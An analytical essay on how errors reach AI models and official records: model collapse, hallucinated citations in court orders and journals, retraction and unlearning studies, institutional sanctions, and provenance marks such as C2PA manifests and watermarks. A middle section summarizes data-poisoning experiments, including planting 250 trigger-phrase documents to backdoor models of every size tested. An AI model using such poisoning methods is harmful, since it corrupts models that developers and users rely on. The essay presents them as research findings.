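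Most research on AI text in training data concerns model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) explains that rare things disappear first. If one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model writes 10,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, the successor never learns about it and can't pass it on. Over enough generations, more common subjects disappear in the same way.

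The researchers tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model. Each generation was trained on text generated by the previous one, and later generations got worse at predicting the original text. They produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation continued with text about translation into more than 100 languages. The decline was minor when the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in each round of training.

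Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that experiments on model collapse usually discard the old data, whereas on the internet new text accumulates alongside the old. They trained a series of small language models on a collection of children's stories. Later models got worse when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but did as well as the first or better when the output was added to it. For a model that generated images of faces, error still rose slowly even when the data accumulated. The language experiment also started from AI text, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the original stories.

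The difference is easiest to see in linear regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on *d* input quantities. Each generation has *T* data points, and the outcomes contain random noise with variance σ². The first model learns from real outcomes, and each later one from outcomes that earlier models generated. The error is the expected squared gap between a model's predictions and the true relationship. Earlier researchers had shown that if new data replace old, the error after *n* generations is:

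σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if the data accumulate, it is:

σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With replacement, each generation's new noise affects the estimate in full. When data accumulates, the batch from generation *i* is only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the estimate by 1/*i* as much. Squaring this gives 1/*i*². The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's.

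| Generation | New data replace old | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The first term in the sum matters most for accepted errors. It comes from noise in the original, real data, and it never shrinks because every later model learns from outcomes that already reflect that noise. Even after infinitely many generations, it accounts for about 61% of the expected error. Accumulation keeps new mistakes from piling up, but it doesn't correct those in the original records. Correcting them would require fresh, independent data, which this model doesn't include.

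### The debate since 2024

Some of the disagreement since then is about what "collapse" means. According to *Position* (2025), researchers can look at the same results and disagree about whether collapse occurred. The eight definitions discussed in *Context Collapse* (2026) range from a rapid decline in performance to the appearance of "hallucinated data". *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a model performing much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data.

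Suppose the regression example has 10 input quantities and each generation adds 111 data points. After 100 generations of accumulation, the error is only 1.63 times the first model's, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues would say the models avoided collapse. But 11,100 real data points would have given an error about 1/180 as large, so by the 2026 definition the models have collapsed badly. Both descriptions are fair, because the models stopped getting worse but learned almost nothing from 99 generations of extra data.

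Papers agree more about the extreme case, in which models train only on one another's output. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) both cite proofs that collapse is then inevitable. When data accumulates, whether models collapse depends on the details. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that a common statistical method can avoid collapse even as the share of real data falls toward zero, but only under standard assumptions. It also constructs artificial examples in which those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on too much accumulated synthetic data can do worse than one trained on the real data alone.

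Many models write text that ends up in one another's training data. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, simulated this in nearly 1,300 training runs with GPT-2, an early language model, and found that the share of synthetic text mattered most. Using text from several models instead of one helped slightly when all the training text was synthetic, and made no difference when half of it was. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that each proposed remedy requires control of the training loop, knowledge of which model wrote the text, or labels. A developer collecting text from the web often has none of these.

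Developers should be able to avoid the worst kind of model collapse by keeping plenty of older human text, and they have strong reasons to do so.

### Why one false claim is a different problem

Model collapse affects everything a model learns, but an accepted error may be one false sentence in a trusted document. If a corpus of almost entirely accurate human writing included an order that cites *Twigg* as law, a model trained on it might learn that *Twigg* is a real case. The training would not cause collapse, and the model's average performance would hardly change.

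Collapse could even remove some accepted errors. In the simplest model that Shumailov and colleagues analyze, each generation copies a random sample of the one before, and eventually only one version remains. The chance that a given version is the one left equals its original share. If 1% of the texts about a precedent misstate what the court decided, the misstatement has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of becoming the only version. Real training is more complicated, but there is no general reason to expect collapse to preserve official errors more often than other rare statements, true or false.

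In this simple model, the effect of a false claim depends on its share of the texts on its own subject, not its share of the whole corpus. As in retrieval, no other texts may contradict an invented case, and a few bad articles may dominate the text available in a language with a small Wikipedia.

### Planting false documents

Experiments in which researchers deliberately add bad documents to training data are closer to the problem. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarizes one by Alber and colleagues, who added false medical information to a popular training dataset. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the false information made up 0.001% of the training data. The resulting models produced 4.8% more harmful completions in response to prompts designed to elicit them. They did just as well on standard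 language benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the problem.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a structured database of medical knowledge. It caught about 92% of the harmful answers, and about a fifth of the answers it flagged were not harmful. The filter is a sensible defense against misinformation from the open web, but it would miss an error that had also reached the database.

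For large models, percentages can overstate how much poisoned data an attack needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

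Training on 250 poisoned documents was enough to make models of every size tested write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

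Souly and colleagues taught models a behavior tied to a trigger that did not appear in the clean text, so nothing there contradicted the lesson. Their result does not show that 250 court orders could establish a false precedent, which would require teaching a model a belief. An invented case name resembles their trigger, but the name of a real case that an order misquotes does not, because it also appears in clean text.

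The doses are also large compared with most accepted errors. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, about the size of Kandpal and colleagues' final mixture, 0.001% is 10 million tokens, or about 6,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues planted. Most of the invented references that Xu and colleagues found in conference papers appeared only once. Even if a corpus repeated its papers six times, a model would see such a reference only six times, and nobody knows whether a model learns as much from six readings of one document as from six documents. The wrong title for *AugMix* is a more plausible candidate because it has been repeated many times.

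Both experiments used text that researchers had designed to do damage. An accepted error is an accident, usually in a document that is mostly true, so its effect on a model could be weaker. But newspapers and legal databases copy official errors, which can put them in many training documents without the effort an attacker would need.

### Has anyone traced an accepted error into a model?

No study seems to have traced a particular AI error from an official record, through training, into a model's answers. The chatbots that described bixonimania in April 2024 had probably found it by searching, so it isn't an example. The closest case is an error that began with a bad scan.

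*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces "vegetative electron microscopy", which is not a scientific technique, to two journal articles from the 1950s. The software that digitized them read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. Retraction Watch (2025) credits this explanation to Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud and had suggested it for a 1959 article. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot.

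By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. The publisher Elsevier at first defended it and later issued a correction.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original articles to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied "vegetative electron microscopy", but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced the error. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as the most likely source.

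This is good evidence that the models learned the phrase in training, since a model is unlikely to invent such an odd combination by itself. How the phrase got into the models is less certain. GPT-3 was also much larger than GPT-2, so it might have memorized rare phrases better even with the same data. And a model that completes a garbled passage from memory may not describe the technique as real when someone asks about it. The phrase came from a scanning error and a translation mistake, not a language model, so the case shows that training can preserve an error in the scientific literature, but not that institutions have accepted an AI error and later models have learned it.

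Retracted papers allow a broader test because journals had formally accepted them. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile articles retracted before October 2023. The models had no web access, but their training data ran until at least mid-2024, late enough to include news of the retractions. They still labeled between 82% and 88% of the articles as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, their details about it were usually wrong.

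The models often replied that the abstract contained no sign of a retraction, so they may have been checking the text for a notice rather than using what they had learned. A model can also be unaware of a retraction without repeating the paper's findings. Still, Thelwall chose well-publicized cases to give the models their best chance, and a correction to an obscure court order would get far less publicity.

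In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested OLMo 3 on 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma, a public corpus used to train the OLMo models. OLMo 3 gave the answer that matched the retracted paper 88% of the time on one set of questions and 85% on another.

This may not show that the model had learned the claims, because the researchers had used OLMo's own answers to decide which questions to keep. Many of the questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, and a model could guess some of the answers from the wording. Llama 3, another company's model, scored 85% and 76%. It may have read the same papers, or the questions may be easy, and nobody can tell which without testing a similar model that had never seen the papers. Some of the claims may also be true, since a journal can retract a paper for reasons other than a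 false conclusion.

Paul and colleagues then tried to make the models forget the claims, a process called unlearning. In one trial, they trained OLMo to forget using the first set of questions. Its matching answers fell from 88% to 45% on that set, but only from 85% to 78% on the second set, which asked about the same claims in different words. They concluded that unlearning mostly suppresses particular wordings. The reverse trial was less discouraging, as training on the second set lowered matching answers on the first from 88% to 55%, so it had affected more than the wording used in training.

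### A test that would settle it

For a convincing test, researchers would train two models on corpora that are identical except that only one includes the official record containing the error. They would ask both models about the false claim in several wordings, without web search, and repeat the training with different random starting points. If the models trained on the record repeated the error much more often, the record would be the cause.

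The second model is essential because a model may invent the same precedent without having seen the court order. A model is much less likely to produce a phrase as odd as "vegetative electron microscopy" without having seen it.

Training two large models just for this would be expensive, but researchers could take a partly trained model and continue training it with and without the record. Souly and colleagues did their language-switching experiment this way. Researchers could then vary the number of copies of the record, or change the label and add a correction as in the proposed CorMedix test. None of these studies measured whether an institution's name matters during training as it does in retrieval.

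### When the answer key is wrong

Developers also train and grade models on questions whose answers they treat as correct. Errors in these answers can do more harm than errors in ordinary text, because they determine what counts as a mistake. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 20. A model that gets everything right will score 98%, while a model that learned the same 20 errors from the same sources can score 100%. A developer who chooses by score will then choose the model with the errors.

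People once wrote most of the answers in training data, but *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* cites evidence that AI output has entered benchmark datasets and the work of people hired online to label data by hand. It doesn't report how many of the resulting labels are wrong.

Thelwall's study shows the effect of a few wrong labels, though AI did not cause them. To measure how often models wrongly call sound articles retracted, he assembled about 34,000 articles that were supposed to be unretracted, but three had in fact been retracted. When he gave the models the full texts, they called an article retracted 63 times, and eight of those answers were correct responses to the three mislabeled articles. Fewer than one label in 10,000 was wrong, yet those labels would have accounted for 13% of the models' apparent mistakes. This proportion grows as models improve,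 because they make fewer real mistakes while the wrong labels remain. Thelwall could find the three articles easily because their titles began with "RETRACTED:", but an accepted error that nobody has noticed has no such marker.

GPT-5 wrote the answer key for Paul and colleagues' benchmark by extracting claims from the papers, and three other models graded the claims. At least two of the three gave a high mark for accuracy to 92.6% of the claims from the retracted-paper set. Two of the graders came from the same company as GPT-5, so they might miss the same errors. Human experts also rated a sample of 75 claims, and their ratings largely agreed with the models'.

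## Which checks and corrections stop an accepted error?

The best time to stop an error is before an institution adopts it. Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a cited case exists before a judge signs the order, but researchers have had only partial success in making a trained model forget a false claim. Software can do much of the checking.

### How a reference checker works

A reference checker works much like the *Lancet* audit's software. It splits a reference list into entries, looks up any permanent identifier, such as a DOI, and compares the record with the entry. If there is no identifier, or the two don't match, it searches for the title, allowing for small differences in spelling and punctuation. It flags whatever it can't find, and a person should then look for the work by hand. Software for court filings works similarly but uses the volume and page number instead of a DOI.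 It should have flagged *Twigg*, because the citation leads to a different case.

It is hard to decide how closely a reference must match a real publication to pass a check. Nature (2026) describes an invented reference whose title resembled that of a real preprint by a researcher named Cabanac. A checker that allows small differences might accept it, while one that requires an exact match would flag every real reference with a misprint. The DOI showed that the reference was invented, because it did not lead to Cabanac's preprint.

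Measured false-alarm rates range from 9% of flagged references in the *Lancet* audit to 90% of flagged papers in the audit by Sakai and colleagues. False alarms are a problem even for good software, because most references are real. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts with 40 references each, and 0.39% of the references are invented, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv in August 2025. Of the 40,000 references, 156 would be invented. A checker that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones will flag about 140 invented references and 398 real ones, so roughly three flags in four will be wrong. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, the number of false alarms falls to about 40, and most flags will be right. Editors should therefore check a flagged reference before concluding that it is invented. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article about the *Lancet* audit found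 that the journal's own Google Scholar links failed for two of the audit's ten references.

Even a perfect checker of this kind would miss a real source cited for a claim it does not contain. It would have passed the three decisions that the June CorMedix opinion got backward. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that such inaccurate citations are the "bigger and more important problem" and that "we are far from being able to even detect them". The same article puts the audit's count of invented references at 4,406, while other accounts give 4,046, and no reference checker would catch this error because the audit itself is real.

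Catching such errors requires opening the source and comparing it with the sentence that cites it. A language model can help, but if the source contains an accepted error, the comparison will confirm the error.

### Florida's rule for court filings

The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) changed the state's rules, effective June 15, so that anyone who signs a court filing, lawyer or not, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." After giving the signer a hearing, a judge may respond to a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

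The signer vouches for the document's grounds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause about authorities has no such qualification. So a lawyer who sincerely trusted a chatbot has still made a false representation, although the judge may consider that sincerity.

Several Florida circuits required people to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate, until the Supreme Court of Florida prohibited these local requirements in favor of the statewide rule. Haber, by contrast, would have lawyers certify whether they used AI. Florida's approach seems better, since an invented case does the same damage whether a person or an AI invented it, and a judge who knows that a lawyer used AI still doesn't know which citations are false.

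The rule has two likely gaps. A judge might read "accurately cited" to mean only that the name, volume and page number are right, and would then have to use the older clause about good grounds against a lawyer who misstated a real decision. The rule also binds the person who signs a filing, and the judge signs a proposed order that a lawyer drafts. It may therefore not cover the drafts that caused the trouble in Georgia and California, though it would cover the earlier briefs that contained some of the same citations.

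Nobody seems to have measured whether Florida's filings have improved. Charlotin's quarterly count of hallucination cases fell after June, but it covers the whole world and was already falling.

### Advice for federal judges

The federal courts' guidance on AI for judges and their staff is only advisory. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described it in a letter to Senator Grassley. An internal task force circulated the guidance on July 31, 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their faulty rulings. It cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases to AI, recommends that they independently verify all AI output, and reminds them that they are accountable for the result. It leaves them to consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

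The judiciary never published this guidance, and nothing seems to have replaced it. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report, says that the task force had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations by September 2026. Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads it, expected more within a year. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are close to shelving wider efforts to write federal court rules on AI because of concerns about burdens on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI.

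More than 60% of federal judges have used an AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% use one daily or weekly, according to the survey in Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). The most common use is legal research, where an unchecked answer can easily put an invented case into an opinion. The survey doesn't show how many judges check the answers they get. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts also doesn't systematically track how often judges act against suspected AI errors in filings, so it has no baseline for telling whether any new policy works.

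The screening of court documents is a promising place to add a citation check. According to InternetUA, three federal appeals courts already use AI to screen tens of thousands of documents for compliance with procedural and technical rules, so that clerks can ask people to fix and resubmit those that fail. Checking citations at the same stage could catch an invented case before any judge reads the argument that relies on it.

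### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv has the harshest penalty of the institutions discussed here. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. An invented reference counts, as does a leftover remark from the chatbot, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, said that banned authors would afterward need to have papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a slightly milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). arXiv will impose this condition in some cases, and will typically lift it after three such papers.

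arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers and takes complaints from readers about those it misses. A person must still decide each case and answer any appeal. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern, told Times Higher Education that thousands of arXiv papers a year could qualify for a ban. Punishing them all would be onerous, but if arXiv punishes only a few, other authors will have little reason to worry.

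His concern looks stronger now than it did in May. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. In October arXiv tightened its limit on how many papers each person can submit, partly to gain time to improve its moderation tools. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that it still received 42,000 papers that month.

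Another objection is that the ban applies to all of a paper's authors. ScienceAlert points out that scientists in large teams each handle their own specialty and trust their colleagues to handle theirs. arXiv has partly accepted this, as Sigurðsson said it would not suspend thousands of members of a big collaboration for one person's offense. For smaller teams, joint responsibility is more reasonable for references than for most errors, because even a biologist who can't check a colleague's statistics can look up a title.

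arXiv does not seem to have published the number of authors it has suspended, and the data of Zhao and colleagues end nine months before the announcement. Repeating their audit on papers from before and after May 2026, with a preprint server that has no such ban for comparison, would show whether the threat has worked.

### Why people who know the risk don't check

Most of these rules assume that people will check AI output if told it may be wrong. Boston University researchers tested this assumption with students, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. The researchers warned the students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks.

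Students who had been warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked the mathematical answers. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, concluded that "awareness alone isn't enough." Some students said they already trusted AI to do mathematics. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate a real deadline.

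The result is more encouraging for reference checking than this conclusion suggests, because the warning worked on the task that involved sources. A specific warning may help when people already half suspect a weakness. But the students were in a laboratory and had just heard the warning, whereas a lawyer may have heard it three years ago. After a court told an Alabama lawyer about one invented precedent, the lawyer promised not to do it again, then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence".

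Feedback and money also help somewhat. In an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, participants relied less on faulty AI when they learned after each item whether they had been right and earned cash for correct answers, though neither measure eliminated the problem. A judge who signs an order citing an invented case may get no feedback for months, if ever.

Another approach is to make people slow down. Haber cites research published by the consulting firm Accenture in which highlighting possible errors in AI text helped users find significantly more of them. But users still noticed only 54% of the omissions, and investigating inaccuracies increased task time by as much as 61%. Haber cautions that the research was not peer-reviewed and may reflect the industry's perspective.

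### Correct the paper or retract it?

Journals have hardly begun to deal with the invented references already in print. By February 2026, publishers had corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on fewer than 2% of the 2,810 papers in the *Lancet* audit, according to Retraction Watch. This figure is a little unfair to publishers, because many of the papers were only months old and may not have been reported. Still, a reader who found one of the invented references that month would almost certainly have seen no warning.

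Editors and researchers disagree about what a publisher should do when a paper contains a hallucinated reference. Former medical journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argued that any such paper should be retracted, because authors are responsible for the whole paper and retractions might make others more careful. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, an academic named Sanders makes the related argument that an invented reference destroys the trust readers need to rely on an article, even if its main conclusions are unaffected.

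Topaz, who led the audit, favors retracting a paper only when the invented references are central to its conclusions, as they may be when 18 of 30 are fake. He thinks a correction is more proportionate for one or two incidental fakes, which he believes are often honest mistakes. David Resnik of the National Institutes of Health also thinks the decision should depend on what the citation supports.

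Topaz and Resnik have the better case when the underlying research is sound, because retracting a good clinical trial over a careless sentence in its introduction would deprive doctors of useful evidence. Bauchner and Rivara are probably right that retraction would deter more people, but publishers could instead deter them by rejecting such manuscripts before publication, without removing anything from the literature.

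Whichever they choose, publishers should name the invented reference in the notice. If they silently delete it from the online version, a researcher who has already copied the reference will find no explanation of the mistake. A notice that reports only "errors in the reference list" is not much better, because it doesn't identify which reference was invented.

### How copies escape a correction

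A correction usually appears on only one document, though many others may contain the false statement. Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, gives an example in the essay *When Errors Become Consensus*. In 2008 a journal retracted a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease because its data were false. Eleven years later, more than 100 papers, reviews and other works had cited it favorably, and almost none mentioned the retraction. Thousands of other articles had cited those works.

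Readers are less likely to learn of a retraction the further they are from the original paper. Suppose one in ten authors who cite a retracted paper mentions the retraction, and one in ten of those who rely on that author's account repeats the warning. A reader at the second step then has a 1% chance of seeing it. The retracted claim is much more likely to be repeated, because it is the reason for the citation.

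Corrections miss each kind of copy for a different reason. A citation-only entry in Google Scholar may remain after one paper is corrected if other papers still list the reference. A downloaded PDF does not change when the journal updates its website. A trained model has no separate copy of the paper to replace, and the models in Thelwall's test failed to identify most of the retractions he asked about.

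Publishers have tools for spreading corrections, including a public database of retractions and a button called Crossmark that lets readers check an article's status. Hu thinks these tools are used inconsistently and mostly don't reach AI models. Hu is involved in two industry efforts to improve this and so has a stake in that view, but the omega-3 example supports it.

### Haber's five stages

Haber proposes interrupting errors at five stages, an approach modeled partly on how organizations respond to computer break-ins. The evidence for these interventions is uneven.

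| Stage | Aim | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Get models to produce fewer errors | Some for invented sources, none for errors already in official records |
| Containment | Get users to check output before using it | Modest effects in experiments |
| Control | Get institutions to check what they adopt | Individual successes, but no controlled trial |
| Mitigation | Correct errors after adoption | Mostly evidence that corrections fall short |
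| Resilience | Update rules and learn from failures | None yet |

Haber regards retrieval as the most promising technology for prevention but acknowledges that it relies on sources being accurate. Control is more likely to work against accepted errors. Wilner and the editor whom Naddaf and Quill interviewed both caught false citations before adopting them, though the bioRxiv results show that ordinary review is not enough. Topaz and his colleagues recommend that publishers run automated checks before peer review. A publisher could test this by screening a random half of its submissions, then comparing the screened and unscreened papers it eventually publishes.

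Haber suggests adding records of AI errors to existing services such as legal citators. The labels on Westlaw and Lexis are a start, but nobody seems to have tested how well they stop an error that a court has accepted.

Haber's plan for resilience is mostly about learning. Haber wants licensing boards to update their advice on AI every two years, and a national clearinghouse to collect anonymous reports of errors, as aviation authorities do. The clearinghouse would help fill the gap in federal statistics. It would do less to correct the record, because someone who reads an anonymous report that a court cited an invented case still won't know which order to distrust.

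### What does checking everything cost?

Haber thinks it would be impractical for people in every profession to verify everything, and prefers to concentrate on the cases with the greatest risk. His point holds for journals if editors check references by hand. At the *Lancet* audit's latest rate of one affected paper in 277, an editor who needs half an hour to check a reference list would spend about 139 hours finding one, and that paper would probably have only one or two invented references. The true rate is likely to be higher than the audit's, but editors would still use their time much better by checking only a short list of references flagged by software.

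Court orders are a stronger candidate for complete checking. Suppose an order cites ten cases and looking them all up takes $80 of a clerk's time. If a missed error costs about as much as the $31,100 that Wilner made two law firms pay, checking saves money when more than one order in 390 contains an invented case. Nobody knows whether invented cases are that common.

This calculation also leaves out the harm to people like Hannah Payne, who is waiting in prison for a new ruling, and to anyone who later relies on a false order. The person who skips the check saves an hour, while most of the harm falls on others. Courts therefore have good reason to require checking instead of letting each judge decide whether it is worthwhile.

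### Are the existing duties enough?

Some people think institutions already have the rules they need. A columnist in NY Daily Record (2026) found it "a bit surreal" that Florida had to put in writing a duty to cite real cases. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts notes that federal judges can already punish lawyers under Rule 11, hold them in contempt or refer them to state disciplinary authorities. arXiv's ban also enforces existing standards, according to CERN Courier. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner, welcomed it because "we have a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms".

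Those who argue that existing duties are enough are largely right about the people who submit false material. The lawyers in the Georgia and California cases did not need a new rule to know that inventing precedents was wrong, and more rules would not have helped the Alabama lawyer. But enforcement depends on someone noticing the false material, so a court that wants to rely on existing duties should still pay for a citation checker.

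The argument is much weaker for those who adopt the material. Rule 11 applies to lawyers and litigants but not to judges, and the federal guidance only recommends that judges verify AI output. In *Payne*, the Georgia Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor who wrote the order but only urged trial judges to watch for AI in the drafts they sign. Wingate's requirement that his staff print every cited case is unusual because it puts the duty to check on the people who issue the ruling.

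## Would marking the origin of official records help?

Judge Wingate's staff now print every case his orders cite, but readers can't see this from the orders. A provenance mark could show it. Such a mark is information attached to a record about who or what produced the record, which sources it came from, and whether it still stands.

A mark can show that a record is authentic, meaning that the court or agency named on it issued it and nobody has altered it since. It can describe how people made the record, including whether they used AI. It can also report whether anyone checked the record's claims.

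People can easily mistake proof that a record is authentic for proof that it is accurate. The order in the dog custody case was authentic, and a digital signature would have confirmed that the commissioner approved every word of it, including the citation to *Twigg*. The signature might also have made the error more persuasive to AI models, because most of the models in Kumar and Chopra's experiment readily deferred to a "verified source".

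### Signatures on official documents

To sign a file digitally, a publisher first calculates a short number, called a hash, from the file's contents. Changing even one comma changes the hash. The publisher then combines the hash with a secret key to make the signature. Anyone can use a matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that publisher and that the file has not changed. The US Government Publishing Office signs PDFs on its GovInfo website this way.

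Many states have a law on the same subject. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, issued the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act in 2011. Some states had stopped printing important legal material and published it only online. According to a summary from the Montana Legislature (2019), the worry was that readers could not tell whether the online text was official and unaltered, or whether it would still be available in 50 or 100 years. Under the act, a state must give readers a way to confirm that official electronic material is unaltered, and must preserve it and keep it open to the public. The state chooses the technology.

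In states that have adopted the act, courts presume that authenticated material is an accurate copy. If a state authenticated an order that cites an invented case, the presumption would be correct, because the copy would match what the judge signed. The act also mostly covers documents other than court orders. According to *UELMA Enactments*, a list from the American Association of Law Libraries, Arizona and California apply it to their constitutions and statutes, and Colorado adds agency rules, but none of the three applies it to court orders.

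Signatures also break easily. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, a 2026 audit of four biomedical databases, found that the same paper can have different underlying characters depending on which database supplies it. A program searching PubMed's abstracts for the dash used in dose ranges would find almost none, because other characters have replaced it. A doctor would hardly notice the replacement, but it would make a signature check on the text fail, just as a changed dose would.

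### Attaching a history to a text

A more ambitious standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose *Content Credentials* explains how it works. Software collects statements about a file, called assertions, such as which tool produced it. It bundles them into a claim and signs the claim on behalf of a person or organization. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest. The signature proves who made the statements but not that they are true, so a lawyer could sign a manifest stating that no AI was involved in a brief that a chatbot wrote.

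Manifests usually go inside photographs and videos. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes three ways to add them to text. A web page can contain the manifest, or a link to it, in code that readers don't see. Computer code and similar files can include it in a comment. For plain text, the program converts the manifest into invisible characters and puts them at the end of the text.

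The plain-text method uses Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode has 256 characters called variation selectors, which are meant to select a version of the preceding character. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each byte of the manifest can become one selector. C2PA recommends this method only when no other is feasible, according to the documentation for another program, *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*.

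Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for Unicode's technical committee, object that C2PA's design breaks the standard's rules for variation selectors. The committee had already considered a proposal for two invisible characters that would declare AI involvement. It generally agreed with reviewers that such information belongs in a document's formatting code and that invisible characters can interfere with searching and display. Constable and Hadley concede that the design is unlikely to interfere in those ways.

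For official records, the position of the characters at the end of the text is a bigger problem. Someone who copies a paragraph from the middle of an order doesn't copy the characters. Copying only the last page includes them, but the check then fails because the hash covers the whole text. C2PA also lets publishers keep manifests in a separate repository, which solves the storage problem, but a reader who has only a paragraph still has to find the right manifest.

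*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 130 other invisible characters survive ordinary handling. All 130 survived posting to LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, although some came back in coded form. At most 20 survived in a PDF, depending on the font. Copying from the PDF preserved 19 of those 20 in Chrome, six in Acrobat and none in Firefox.

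Li and colleagues reconstructed six procedures for cleaning training data, and five of them removed none of the characters they tested. The sixth, used for a corpus called the Pile, removed seven, including the one that marks the start of C2PA's plain-text manifest. The study did not test variation selectors, so its results are only a rough guide to how well a manifest would survive. But courts generally issue orders as PDFs, the format in which invisible characters survived least well.

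### Watermarks in AI text

A watermark puts the mark in the words themselves. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two groups at each step, and the model slightly favors one group. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count how often the text uses favored tokens.

Suppose each group contains half the tokens. A person who doesn't know the key will use favored tokens about half the time, while the watermarked model uses them 60% of the time. In a 200-token passage, the model would use about 120, and a person would use that many by chance about 0.3% of the time. In a 1,000-token passage, the model would use about 600, and the chance of a person doing so is less than one in a billion. If an editor rewrites half of the 200-token passage, the expected count falls to 110, which a person would reach about 9% of the time, too often to justify accusing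 anyone.

A watermark in a text's wording can survive copying, printing and scanning because the wording does. However, it shows only that a model probably wrote the text, and it can't be used to tell a correct citation from an invented one.

| Mark | Copying one paragraph | Printing and scanning | Conversion to plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on a PDF | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| C2PA manifest in invisible characters | Lost or no longer valid | Lost | Depends on the software |
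| Watermark | Survives, but may be too weak to detect | Survives, apart from scanning errors | Survives |
| Visible warning | Survives only if it is in the paragraph | Survives | Usually survives |

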